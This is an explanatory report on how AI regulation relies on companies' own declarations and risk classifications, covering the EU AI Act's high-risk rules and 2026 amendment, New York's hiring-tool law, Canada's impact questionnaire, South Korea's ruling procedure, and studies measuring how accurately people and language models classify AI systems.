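# Can AI oversight rely on self-declared AI use and self-classified risk?

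## How self-declaration works in AI oversight

In AI oversight, self-declaration is a regulated party's own statement that it uses, makes or sells an AI system, or that it does not. It is usually followed by self-classification, in which the same party decides which legal risk class its system falls in. Many AI laws, including the European Union's AI Act and New York City's law on hiring software, start from these two statements. The authorities that enforce such laws get most of their information about AI in use from the companies that use or sell it.

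A firm might buy software that reads each job applicant's CV, compares it with the job description and records of earlier hires, and gives the recruiter a top five. Before anyone outside learns of the program, someone has to decide whether it is AI, whether a law covers it, and how risky it is under that law. The EU answers the last question fairly clearly. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a set of worked examples, treats such a ranking tool as high-risk, the class with the heaviest duties short of a ban. The tool stays high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are still a primary input to their decision. The same product could also include a tool that only arranges the information in CVs into a searchable database, which is exempt, and one that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording, which falls outside the hiring rules altogether.

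### From recognising the AI to paying the fine

Self-declaration starts with a firm deciding whether its software is AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require an AI system to infer from its input how to generate a prediction, a recommendation or some other output, whereas ordinary software executes rules that people wrote. Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system*, a law firm's web page, gives Excel formulas and database queries that sort or filter as examples of ordinary software. So a filter that drops job applicants with under five years' experience is not AI, but a ranking learned from past hires is. Some cases are less clear. An expert system, which draws conclusions from knowledge that human specialists have encoded, counts as AI even though people supplied its rules, and the European Commission warns against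 applying the definition mechanically. A firm that decides its software is not AI does not record that decision anywhere, so the overseer does not see it.

The next question is scope, meaning whom the law covers and from when. The AI Act divides most of its duties between the provider, who develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. According to the text of the Act on ETO Agora, an online collection of AI laws, it also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. The hiring firm is a deployer, but it can become a provider without noticing. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system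 so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. A firm could do this by setting an office chatbot to rank applicants. The high-risk rules for hiring tools start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. In New York, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers have "unfettered discretion" to determine whether the law covers them, and here too the overseer sees nothing unless someone complains.

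The risk class depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission says providers are responsible for making this judgement, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. A hiring tool is high-risk by default because hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive areas, but Article 6(3) lets the provider conclude that its own tool is exempt, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the document covers why the system would be high-risk, which condition for exemption applies and why, and why the system does no profiling (automated evaluation of a person's traits or behaviour, which rules the exemption out). The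 provider keeps the document in its own files, but national authorities should be able to request it under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

The overseer receives information without asking only through filing. Under the rule reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49*, a provider must register itself and its system in an EU database before selling the system, whether it is high-risk or exempted. The only deployers that must register are public bodies and those acting for them. The private employer in the example files nothing, so the authority can look up the ranking tool and its vendor but will find no entries from the companies that use it to rank people. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot read. New York's law instead requires the employer to publish information.

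According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, an authority must evaluate a system that its provider has exempted if the authority has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk. Authorities may also run their own checks using the database. This is the first point in the process where an official examines the classification itself, and it depends on the authority first having grounds for suspicion. It also depends on competent checking. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, in a December 2025 audit, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because its compliance reviews were inaccurate.

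The last steps are correction and punishment, which the EU treats separately. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to make it comply within a set period. A provider that does so in time need not pay a fine for the mistake, but one that misses the deadline is fined. The provider is also fined, even if it meets the deadline, if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to escape the requirements.

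### Why legislators choose it

There are decent reasons to rely on self-declaration, although it can look naive because the party that would bear the duties decides whether it has them.

One reason to rely on self-declaration is that the vendor knows from the start whether the ranking tool learned from past hires, what data it takes in and what it was built to do. An official would have to ask the vendor for this information, and so would still be relying on a self-declaration, but with a delay. This reason is especially strong for intended purpose, which depends partly on the vendor's plans.

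Another reason for self-classification is the number of AI systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, most pose limited or no risk. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails is an AI system under the Commission's definition, and an office that had to classify every spam filter in Europe would have little time left for riskier systems such as hiring tools. The offices are also not large or settled. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* cites the late arrival of national governance and technical standards as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also asks the Commission to give its AI Office, the EU-level supervisor, enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which suggests that the office does not yet have enough.

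Requiring prior approval would also make every product wait for a decision, and software that changes every few weeks might have to wait again. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the Act as making this trade-off, weighing how much a rule reduces risk against its impact on providers, deployers and regulators. The balance differs between cases. For instance, an AI safety component in a product that already needs an outside assessment is high-risk because of that need, which leaves its maker much less to decide.

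These are good arguments for letting the provider make the first declaration, but weaker ones for accepting it without checking. The provider's better knowledge also makes its declaration hard to contradict. Gasiola and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to seek a lower risk class because their duties increase with the class.

### Four reasons for a missing or wrong declaration

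Suppose the authority finds a ranking tool that is missing from the database, or that is listed as exempt when it should be high-risk. The error could have any of four causes, and the authority cannot tell which from the entry or its absence.

A company may not know how its staff use AI, or that their use may have made it a provider. For example, a manager might paste forty CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best five without anyone in the legal department knowing.

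A company may also know about the tool but honestly misread the rule. A vendor might reason that its ranking is a minor procedural aid because a human recruiter always makes the final choice. The European Commission's examples contradict that reasoning, but the mistake is understandable, and the Data Protection Report concedes that the distinction between exempt and non-exempt hiring tools can be fine. The official examples are also slightly inconsistent, since the Commission calls both the CV database and an interview scheduler narrow procedural tasks but cites point (d) of the exemption for the database and point (a) for the scheduler.

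Strategic wording is harder to identify. The vendor knows what customers do with the product but describes it so that it falls into the lower risk class. For example, it calls the ranking tool a "candidate organiser" and forbids its use for selection in the terms of service. Each statement may be defensible by itself. The European Commission's draft treats such a disclaimer as insufficient where the examples and the product's positioning promote the excluded use. It also treats a system as intended for high-risk uses if the provider advertises it as good for nearly everything without consistently ruling those uses out. The draft is not binding, and the Court of Justice may interpret the Act differently. Gasiola and colleagues describe a similar practice involving measurements, which they call "risk hacking". If companies choose how to measure risk, they can adjust a system's measurable features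 until it scores low enough.

The last cause is concealment. The company knows that it has to declare the system and says nothing, or lies.

Honest misreading and strategic wording both tend to produce under-classification, where a system is placed in a lower risk class than the law requires. Ignorance and concealment more often result in undeclared AI, which the overseer or the people affected should have been told about but were not. But a remedy has to fit the cause, because what works against one cause can be useless or even harmful against another.

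Companies that break a rule because they don't know what their software does need information. Vendors could be required to tell customers what is inside a product, or companies could be required to keep an inventory, which makes someone check. Fines do little for companies that don't know they are breaking a rule. A fine that depends on motive may even make things worse in some cases, since a company that never asked what its software does can hardly have misclassified it on purpose. Companies that misread the rules in good faith need clear rules, worked examples, a help desk, and a way to correct mistakes easily. The EU offers some version of all of these.

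The worked examples also help vendors word their descriptions to avoid scrutiny. A vendor who reads that "organising information in CVs" passes and ranking does not knows which phrase to put in the brochure. To catch this, an official has to compare the brochure with the technical file or run the tool. Guidance does not prevent concealment. That requires a way to find undeclared systems and a penalty large enough to deter a company even after it accounts for the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers a false or missing declaration.

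The EU's separate treatment of error and evasion follows the same logic and seems right in principle, but in practice the authority has to prove a motive. A provider that deliberately under-classified its system will probably have a written assessment on file that may look much like an honest one.

### What an empty register means

A register lists only the companies that declared a tool, so an overseer will have difficulty using it to judge how a law is working across a whole market. A company may be missing because it has no such tool, because the law exempts its tool, or because it is evading the law. This is a selection problem, because the companies themselves decide whether they appear in the data.

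The clearest numbers come from New York City, where the law requires employers using covered hiring tools to post a bias audit and a notice to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The audit count could be read as a compliance rate of under 5% if all 391 employers used covered tools, but nobody outside the employers knows how many did.

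The compliance rate depends on an unknown number, the share of employers that use a tool the law covers. Let *u* be that share, and let *d* be the share that posted an audit, here 0.046. If only covered employers post audits, the compliance rate is *d*/*u*, and the chance that an employer that posted no audit is breaking the law is (*u* − *d*)/(1 − *d*). If 5% of employers use covered tools, about 92% of those complied, and an employer that posted no audit has about a 0.4% chance of being in breach. If 60% use them, compliance drops to about 8%, and the chance of breach rises to 58%. These values of *u* are illustrations, not estimates, but both are consistent with the same 18 audits. Having more investigators check more websites would measure *d* more precisely but would not reveal *u*.

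An overseer therefore has to check both that declarations are correct and that nothing is missing from them. To check whether the ranking tool is really a narrow procedural aid, as the company claims in its entry, an official can start from that entry, ask for the assessment and test the product. An official looking for undeclared systems has no entry to start from. If a company describes three tools accurately and leaves out a fourth, everything in its declaration is still correct. An authority could verify every entry in the EU database, find no errors, and still not know what share of Europe's high-risk systems the database includes.

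To judge whether declarations are complete, the overseer needs information that doesn't depend on a company's decision to declare. One source is third-party reporting, such as a software vendor's customer list, which the overseer can compare with employers' own filings. Another is a random audit, in which officials select companies by lot, check which AI systems each one runs, and estimate from the sample how much goes undeclared. In the New York example, the audit would provide an estimate of *u*.

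The EU's register narrows the gap in one respect. A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption must still register its system, which gives authorities a record to follow up. An interview scheduler therefore appears in the database if its provider obeys the law. The 2026 amendment kept this duty but reduced what the entry must contain, so officials have less to check at first sight. The database has no entry if the provider decided at an earlier step that its product was not AI, or that it fell outside the listed uses, as the checker of job advertisements does. Those decisions may be sound, but a provider trying to avoid the rules would also prefer them because they leave no record.

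## Which laws let companies classify their own AI systems

The EU AI Act leaves most risk classification to the provider, who answers a series of questions in order and can stop at the first answer that exempts the product from the high-risk rules. Legislators rewrote parts of this process in July 2026. Canada requires its federal agencies to fill in a scored questionnaire, and South Korea lets a company ask a ministry for a ruling.

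The provider first decides whether its system meets the Act's definition of AI, which requires inference rather than fixed rules. The definition, as worded in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, does not require a system to keep learning after its release, so a ranking model that its vendor stopped training last year still counts as AI. The provider also decides whether an exclusion applies. For example, the Act does not cover systems that exist solely for scientific research or exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

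### AI inside regulated products

A system can then be high-risk by either of two routes. One is Article 6(1), which covers AI in products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The AI is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body before sale).

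A lift maker has little control over whether lift law requires an outside check, but the scope of that condition is changing. According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Commission interprets it broadly in draft guidelines, which would bring in substantially more systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 amendment also known as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, narrows the condition by excluding products that need the outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

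The meaning of "safety component" is more open to argument. The term covers a component that fulfils a safety function, and also any component whose failure endangers people or property. Under a definition added by the amendment, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The provider determines that purpose, according to recital 7 in the law's explanatory preamble. Systems meant only for user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or similar purposes have no safety function. The European Parliament and Council said they made the change because the old wording was unclear and risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the danger warranted.

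A lift maker that adds a model to predict where people are waiting and send the cars there can fairly describe its purpose as service efficiency. If the model also decides when the doors close, that description is not enough, because a new Article 6(1b) treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even when its stated use is only automation or convenience. An official can therefore argue from what happens when the model fails, regardless of how the maker describes it. This is a reasonable safeguard, but only if an official checks. A maker that decides its model is not a safety component doesn't have to register that decision, because the duty to register a decision against high-risk status comes with the Article 6(3) exemption, which the European Commission notes does not apply to products under Article 6(1).

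Under the amendment, Article 6(1) still determines whether AI in machinery is high-risk, but the requirements will come from machinery law, which the Commission must supplement in time for August 2028.

### The listed uses

The other route, Article 6(2), relies on Annex III instead of product law. Annex III names eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area are high-risk, though the Commission can amend the list.

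In the European Commission's draft, this step depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the result. Nor does it matter if nobody has used the system yet, because the provider has to decide before selling it.

Small differences in a system's purpose can determine whether it is on the list. A system that scores a person's creditworthiness is on the list, but one that scores a company from its balance sheet is not. The draft also leaves out checks on an owner who personally guarantees the company's loan, because the credit mainly benefits the company. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf, so its system does not count as law enforcement. That could change if the police had delegated the work to the firm.

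The provider writes the documents that define a system's intended purpose, so it also writes most of the evidence that anyone could use to dispute the system's class. In its draft, the European Commission tries to limit this advantage. It rejects a disclaimer that the sales material contradicts, and it wants any restriction on use to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's documents. This goes a little beyond the text of the Act, which puts foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose. The Commission could reply that a use the provider has left open is not misuse, but no court has decided this yet.

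A careful vendor can still meet the Commission's standard. If an office chatbot's contract, website and demonstrations consistently rule out hiring, then hiring is not part of its intended purpose, and an employer who uses it to rank applicants may become the provider. The vendor would normally have to help the new provider with documentation and technical access, but Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, exempts a vendor that clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A consistent disclaimer can therefore shift both the classification and the compliance work to an employer who probably knows much less about the model.

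### The exemption

A system with a listed use is high-risk unless its provider can claim the Article 6(3) exemption. It has four conditions, and meeting any one of them is enough. The European Commission gives examples of each:

- (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task. It may sort school applications by the grade applied for, but it may not label documents "useful" or "less useful", or score them.
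- (b) It improves the result of a human activity that someone has already completed. Flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work is fine. Proposing a substantially different solution is not.
- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. It may point out anomalies in a teacher's grading, but a person has to review the case properly before the grade changes.
- (d) It prepares for an assessment. It may show a benefits official the relevant legal provisions, but it may not recommend what to do with the claim.

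The conditions for exemption share the idea that the system should not materially influence the decision. The Commission says that providers must read these conditions narrowly because they are an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. But it also says that there is no separate assessment of whether the system is dangerous, so a tool that meets a condition can be exempt even though some risk remains. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it also means that a provider who describes the task in a way that meets a condition never has to show that the tool is safe.

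A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Predicting how well someone will do a job is profiling, but sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

A system can also lose the exemption by profiling someone other than the obvious subject. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring decisions, which might satisfy condition (c). The exemption doesn't apply, however, because the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

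The profiling rule is probably the hardest part of Article 6(3) to avoid through wording, because it depends on what the system does with personal data. An official who suspects that a vendor has wrongly labeled a ranking tool "preparatory" can check whether the tool evaluates applicants, without having to settle whether the label is right.

### One CV tool, two descriptions

A vendor with a product that reads CVs could describe it as ranking applicants or as putting their applications into a uniform format. The table shows how the test applies to each description, assuming that description is true.

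| Step | "Ranks applicants" | "Formats applications" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it AI? | Yes, if it learned the ranking from past hires | Yes, if it infers how to extract the information; no, if it only follows fixed rules |
| Is the use listed? | Yes, it evaluates candidates | Probably, since it analyses applications |
| Does a condition for exemption apply? | No, it produces scores that feed the decision | Yes, a procedural or preparatory task |
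| Does it profile people? | Yes, it judges their suitability | No, if it only rearranges what they wrote |
| What must the vendor do? | Meet all the high-risk duties | Write an assessment and register |
| What must the employer do? | Meet a deployer's high-risk duties | Nothing under the high-risk rules |

A vendor can describe a high-risk hiring tool as an exempt one. The European Commission allows an exempt tool to convert file formats or sort degrees into standard categories, provided it attaches no evaluative weight to them. A tool that produces competence profiles on which shortlisting depends is high-risk. So a tool sold as a "formatter" may be high-risk if it also adds two lines on each applicant's strengths or shows the best matches at the top of the screen. The vendor can leave both features out of its description, and an official who reads only that description would then miss them.

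Under the rules as written, a vendor gains little by splitting its product into modules. If one module formats CVs and another scores them, the Commission treats the two as a single system, and the formatting module loses its exemption when their joint output influences the decision. A module can keep its exemption only if it is separable and does not contribute to the scores.

A more awkward gap in the draft is that similar tools can face different registration rules. The draft treats purely descriptive analysis of applications as a preparatory task, so the tool is exempt but the vendor must register it. It also says that software which merely presents facts, such as an unaltered employment history, may fall outside the listed use, in which case the vendor has nothing to register. Many vendors could honestly choose either description, and the second involves less work and leaves no registration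 record.

Small differences in what the AI does can also change how other hiring tools are classified. The Commission would exempt a tool that only writes up a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications as a job description. But a tool that works out the required qualifications from a general description of the job is high-risk, because those qualifications help determine who gets hired.

### After the provider has decided

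A provider that claims the exemption must complete the written assessment under Article 6(4) and the database entry under Article 49(2) before the product goes on sale. The European Commission expects the assessment to describe the intended purpose as well as the reasons for the exemption. It also encourages employers and other buyers to look the exemption up in the database. This is sensible because the provider's decision also removes their high-risk duties as deployers, and an employer who relies on a wrong exemption may skip duties that still apply.

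A provider that accepts the high-risk label still does much of the compliance checking itself. Article 43 governs conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body. Providers of biometric systems, the eighth area, may need an outside assessor, particularly if they haven't applied the official technical standards.

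AI in products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer assess itself if it has applied harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament and Council kept that option, but only for manufacturers that apply standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that also cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one such AI standard, on quality management, so few manufacturers could use the self-assessment option at that point.

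Article 80 lets authorities re-examine an exempted system, but it isn't aimed at providers that decided at an earlier step that their product was not AI or had no listed use. In those cases, authorities have only their general market surveillance powers and no written assessment to request.

The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office sole charge of supervising the company that sells the CV tool, as provider, if that company also built the general-purpose model underneath it. A national authority that suspects a breach has to send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The Office may well understand the model better than a national authority would, but a rejected applicant will probably complain to the national authority, which then has to build a case without supervising the provider itself.

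### The dispute over the register

The duty to register exempted systems remains, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing it as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. It argued that registration was a disproportionate burden because exempted systems pose no significant risk, and that authorities could still ask for the written assessment.

A database full of duplicate-file detectors is not much use, and it could make the entries that deserve attention harder to find. But the argument that exempted systems pose no significant risk assumes that providers classified them correctly, which registration is there to check. Without the register, an authority would often not know that there was an assessment to ask for.

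The EU's data protection authorities similarly warned in their joint opinion of 20 January 2026 that the change would reduce accountability and give providers an incentive to claim the exemption when they shouldn't. Digital-rights groups such as European Digital Rights (EDRi) also opposed it, because a company could then exempt itself without the public finding out. The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council, also wanted to restore the duty.

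They got it, in a reduced form. In recital 22 the European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and then say that it should be simpler and more proportionate. The amendment does this by deleting two items from the information that Annex VIII requires for an exempted system:

- point 7, a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considers the system not high-risk
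- point 9, the member states in which the system is on the market or in use

The entry still lists the provider, the product, its intended purpose, the condition the provider relies on and whether the system remains on the market. An official can see that a vendor has claimed condition (d) for its CV tool, but not why the vendor thinks the condition applies.

Removing point 9 may not matter much for software that anyone in Europe can buy online, although a national authority can no longer tell from the entry whether the tool is in use in its own country. Removing point 7 seems worse. The provider must still write down its grounds, so a short summary would have added very little work. It would also have let officials, journalists and competitors spot weak reasoning without first requesting the file, which journalists and competitors have no right to request.

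The civil-society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have since argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should therefore build the capacity to check them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their examples, computing power and test results, concern the largest general-purpose models rather than hiring tools.

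None of the high-risk classifications has legal effect yet. The European Parliament and Council moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A vendor that lawfully sold or supplied a system, such as a CV tool, before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. When software changes every few weeks, the vendor will again be the first to decide which updates are significant.

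The guidelines are also late. They were due in February 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), and the Commission published a draft on 19 May. The final version doesn't seem to be out. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November covers the Commission's latest AI Act drafts, including a template for impact assessments, but doesn't report its release. In its summary, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expects the final version before the high-risk duties begin and expects authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark. Until then, the distinction between formatting and ranking depends on a draft that the Commission may still change.

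### Canada's questionnaire and South Korea's ruling

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal agencies rather than companies. Before using a system to make or support administrative decisions, an agency must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has about a hundred questions. Some cover risk, such as whom the decision affects and whether its effects are reversible, and others cover safeguards, such as consultation and data quality checks.

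The questionnaire converts the agency's risk answers into a percentage of the maximum score and assigns the system one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. If the agency earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the risk score is reduced by 15%. A system with a raw score of 55% would drop from level III to level II. Higher levels carry heavier duties, including more human involvement in the decision.

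This is also self-classification, because the agency fills in the questionnaire itself. But it can't simply conclude that its system is a minor procedural aid. It has to give particular answers to get a lower level and publish the results, so an outsider who knows the program can identify a wrong answer. The EU, by contrast, has just removed the provider's reasons from the public entry. Under a points system, though, an agency that scores just above a boundary knows exactly how many points it needs to lose, which is close to the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues worry about. The questionnaire also doesn't cover a private employer's CV tool.

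Article 33 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to review in advance whether their AI systems are "high-impact". High-impact systems carry heavier duties and include those used to judge people in hiring and loan applications. A company that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether its system is high-impact, and the ministry can consult an expert committee.

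In the EU, a provider in doubt can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or a market surveillance authority, but the Act gives it no procedure for obtaining a formal decision on its system's class before sale. The Korean procedure would be more useful to the vendor of the CV formatter, who may not know whether a two-line summary of each applicant makes the tool high-impact. It would do little about a vendor that knows its tool ranks people and calls it a formatter, because asking is optional and a company that concludes its system is not high-impact doesn't have to tell the ministry.

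## How accurately people classify AI systems when they try to

A company that wants to classify its AI system's risk correctly can still get it wrong. Few researchers have measured how often this happens, and the most direct experiment was small and used a draft of the AI Act.

### Sixteen people, eight systems

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background. Each person sorted eight one-line descriptions of AI systems into the draft Act's four risk classes, which were unacceptable (banned), high, limited and minimal. They classified the first four using only the relevant parts of the draft, then received a decision tree, a chart of 20 questions that leads to a class, to use as well for the other four. The researchers rotated the descriptions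 so eight people classified each one without the tree and the other eight classified it with the tree.

Four of the cases, including a spam filter, were "obvious" because the draft itself mentioned them. The other four came from publications that had described them as difficult. One was a social robot that records the behaviour of autistic children to assist their treatment. The researchers scored accuracy only on the obvious cases, for which they had an answer key.

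| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, obvious cases | 21 of 32 (65.6%) | 23 of 32 (71.9%) |
| – people with a legal background | 10 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| – everyone else | 11 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Agreement (alpha), obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement (alpha), difficult cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The tree's whole benefit in accuracy is one extra right answer among the lawyers and one among the others. That could easily be luck. A rough 95% interval for the unaided score runs from 48% to 80%, and even that is too narrow, since it treats the 32 answers as independent when they came from 14 people looking at four cases. (The rotation gave the other two only difficult cases to classify without the tree.)

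The participants got a third of the easy cases wrong, but they spent only about a minute and a half on each case and knew nothing about the system beyond the description. A vendor classifying its own CV tool knows what the tool does and might take longer.

The answer key is also somewhat unreliable. It rates one of the "obvious" cases, a system that recognises patients' emotions, as high-risk, but nearly half of the people who used the tree chose limited risk. Hanif and colleagues list emotion recognition among the changes that the final Act made to the biometrics area, so it isn't clear that the draft made this system high-risk at all. Correcting the key would barely change the score, because the answers split almost evenly, but the doubt about this case suggests that "obvious" cases are hard to find.

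### Agreement beyond chance

The difficult cases have no agreed answer, so the researchers could only check whether people agreed with each other. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the disagreement between the raters, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. Suppose two lawyers sort 100 systems into "high-risk" and "not high-risk" and disagree on 20. If half of all their labels are "high-risk", random assignment would produce about 50 disagreements, so alpha is roughly 1 − 20/50 = 0.6. If 90% of their labels are "high-risk", random assignment would produce about 18 disagreements, and alpha falls to about −0.1, although the lawyers still agree on 80 systems.

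An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, values above 0.8 are satisfactory and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. The highest value in this experiment was 0.51, for lawyers judging the obvious cases without the tree. Lopsided labels are not a good explanation for the low agreement on the obvious cases, since those four cases have four different right answers. People without a legal background scored −0.03 on the difficult cases with the tree, which is no better than chance.

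Lopsided labels do explain the low alpha in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, November 2026). Five AI ethics experts rated the output of a tool that reads a system's documentation, works out its risk class and lists what the Act requires of it. On whether the requirements were correct, 91% of the pairs of experts fell on the same side of the pass mark, yet alpha was −0.13 because nearly every score was high. An alpha near zero can mean that experts disagree or that nearly all their answers are alike, and telling which requires looking at the raw answers.

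All five experts classified a CV-ranking tool as high-risk. They disagreed about a program that outlines body parts in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one couldn't tell. The researchers had chosen this program because its classification was contestable, and the experts had seen the tool's output before they answered, so the results don't estimate how often experts disagree. They are consistent with the earlier experiment, where people agreed more on a plain example from the Act's list than on other cases.

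### What confused people at one company

Self-classification usually falls to people who know the product, the group studied in *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025). In the study, 78 employees of a company with over 100,000 staff applied the final Act's classification rules using a web tool with built-in definitions and examples.

The researchers watched the first 11 employees each classify one of their own projects. Some had trouble from the start because they couldn't tell whether their software met the definition of AI. The European Commission had not yet published its guidelines on that definition. The term "safety component" also caused difficulty, partly because the AI Act and machinery law define it differently. An engineer used to the machinery definition could apply it to the AI Act and get the wrong class without noticing.

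The product-law route to high-risk status was probably the worst obstacle. To decide whether a system is high-risk by this route, an employee has to know which of about 20 EU product laws cover it and whether the relevant one requires an outside check. A lift maker knows lift law, but a team building a fault predictor that customers might install in lifts, trains or factory robots would have to know several laws in detail and guess who will buy it.

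Half of those who answered a follow-up question said they felt confident classifying a system with the tool. In the second phase, another 67 employees used it on their own. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the one about product law. The employees rated access to an expert as the most helpful support, but only six of the 67 clicked on the expert's contact details. They opened the definitions and examples much more often.

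None of these figures measures accuracy, because the employees classified real systems for which nobody had established a right answer. Schnitzer and colleagues saw some employees misread a term and end up in the wrong class, but they don't say how many. The employees' confidence is also a poor measure of accuracy, as the engineer with the machinery definition shows.

### How many systems are high-risk

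If people can't agree on individual systems, estimates of how many are high-risk will be uncertain too. In March 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. It classified 106 systems for ordinary business functions under the drafts of the Act at the time. It found 19 high-risk (18%), 44 low-risk (42%) and one that might be banned. The other 42 (40%) were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

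Human resources was the exception, with nine of ten systems classified as high-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. Undefined terms in the drafts caused some of the uncertainty, but appliedAI concedes that sparse system descriptions also contributed, and that more detail might have resolved some cases.

Its sister institute, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, repeated the exercise on a larger scale under the final Act. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) covers 628 German AI startups with 2,451 use cases. Five language models classified each use case, and human experts reviewed the results. They couldn't classify 69 of the startups. Of the other 559 startups, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk.

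In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that this estimate doesn't hold for German startups, but its figure isn't directly comparable because it counted startups, not applications, and put each startup in the class of its riskiest product. A firm with a high-risk CV ranker and three harmless text tools, for example, counts as one high-risk startup.

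The share of use cases that are high-risk could be much lower than 25%. Each of the 142 high-risk startups has at least one high-risk use case, so at least 142 of the 2,451 use cases (about 6%) are high-risk. If all of those startups' use cases are high-risk, and they have about as many each as the other startups, the share is about 25%. Most of the Commission's range falls between these figures, so the study doesn't refute it. Startups also aren't a representative sample of AI systems, since the sample excludes in-house systems such as a bank's or a factory's.

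Two other choices affect the result. The institute did not apply the Article 6(3) exemption, which would probably remove some of the 142. It also relied on a language model's summaries of public descriptions, mostly from startups' websites. These leave out facts that determine the risk class. For example, the institute says a shift-planning tool may be low-risk if it relies on predicted customer numbers and high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics, but a startup might well write only that its tool "optimises rosters". The institute classified no startup in the sample as prohibited, but few firms would describe a banned practice on their website.

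### Language models as classifiers

Companies will probably ask a language model about their risk class before they ask a lawyer, and an overseer could use one to screen thousands of register entries. The German startup study offers a rough check on how well this works. Its tool took the majority label from five models from 2024–25, including ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That label matched the final human label for 501 of the 559 startups (89.6%).

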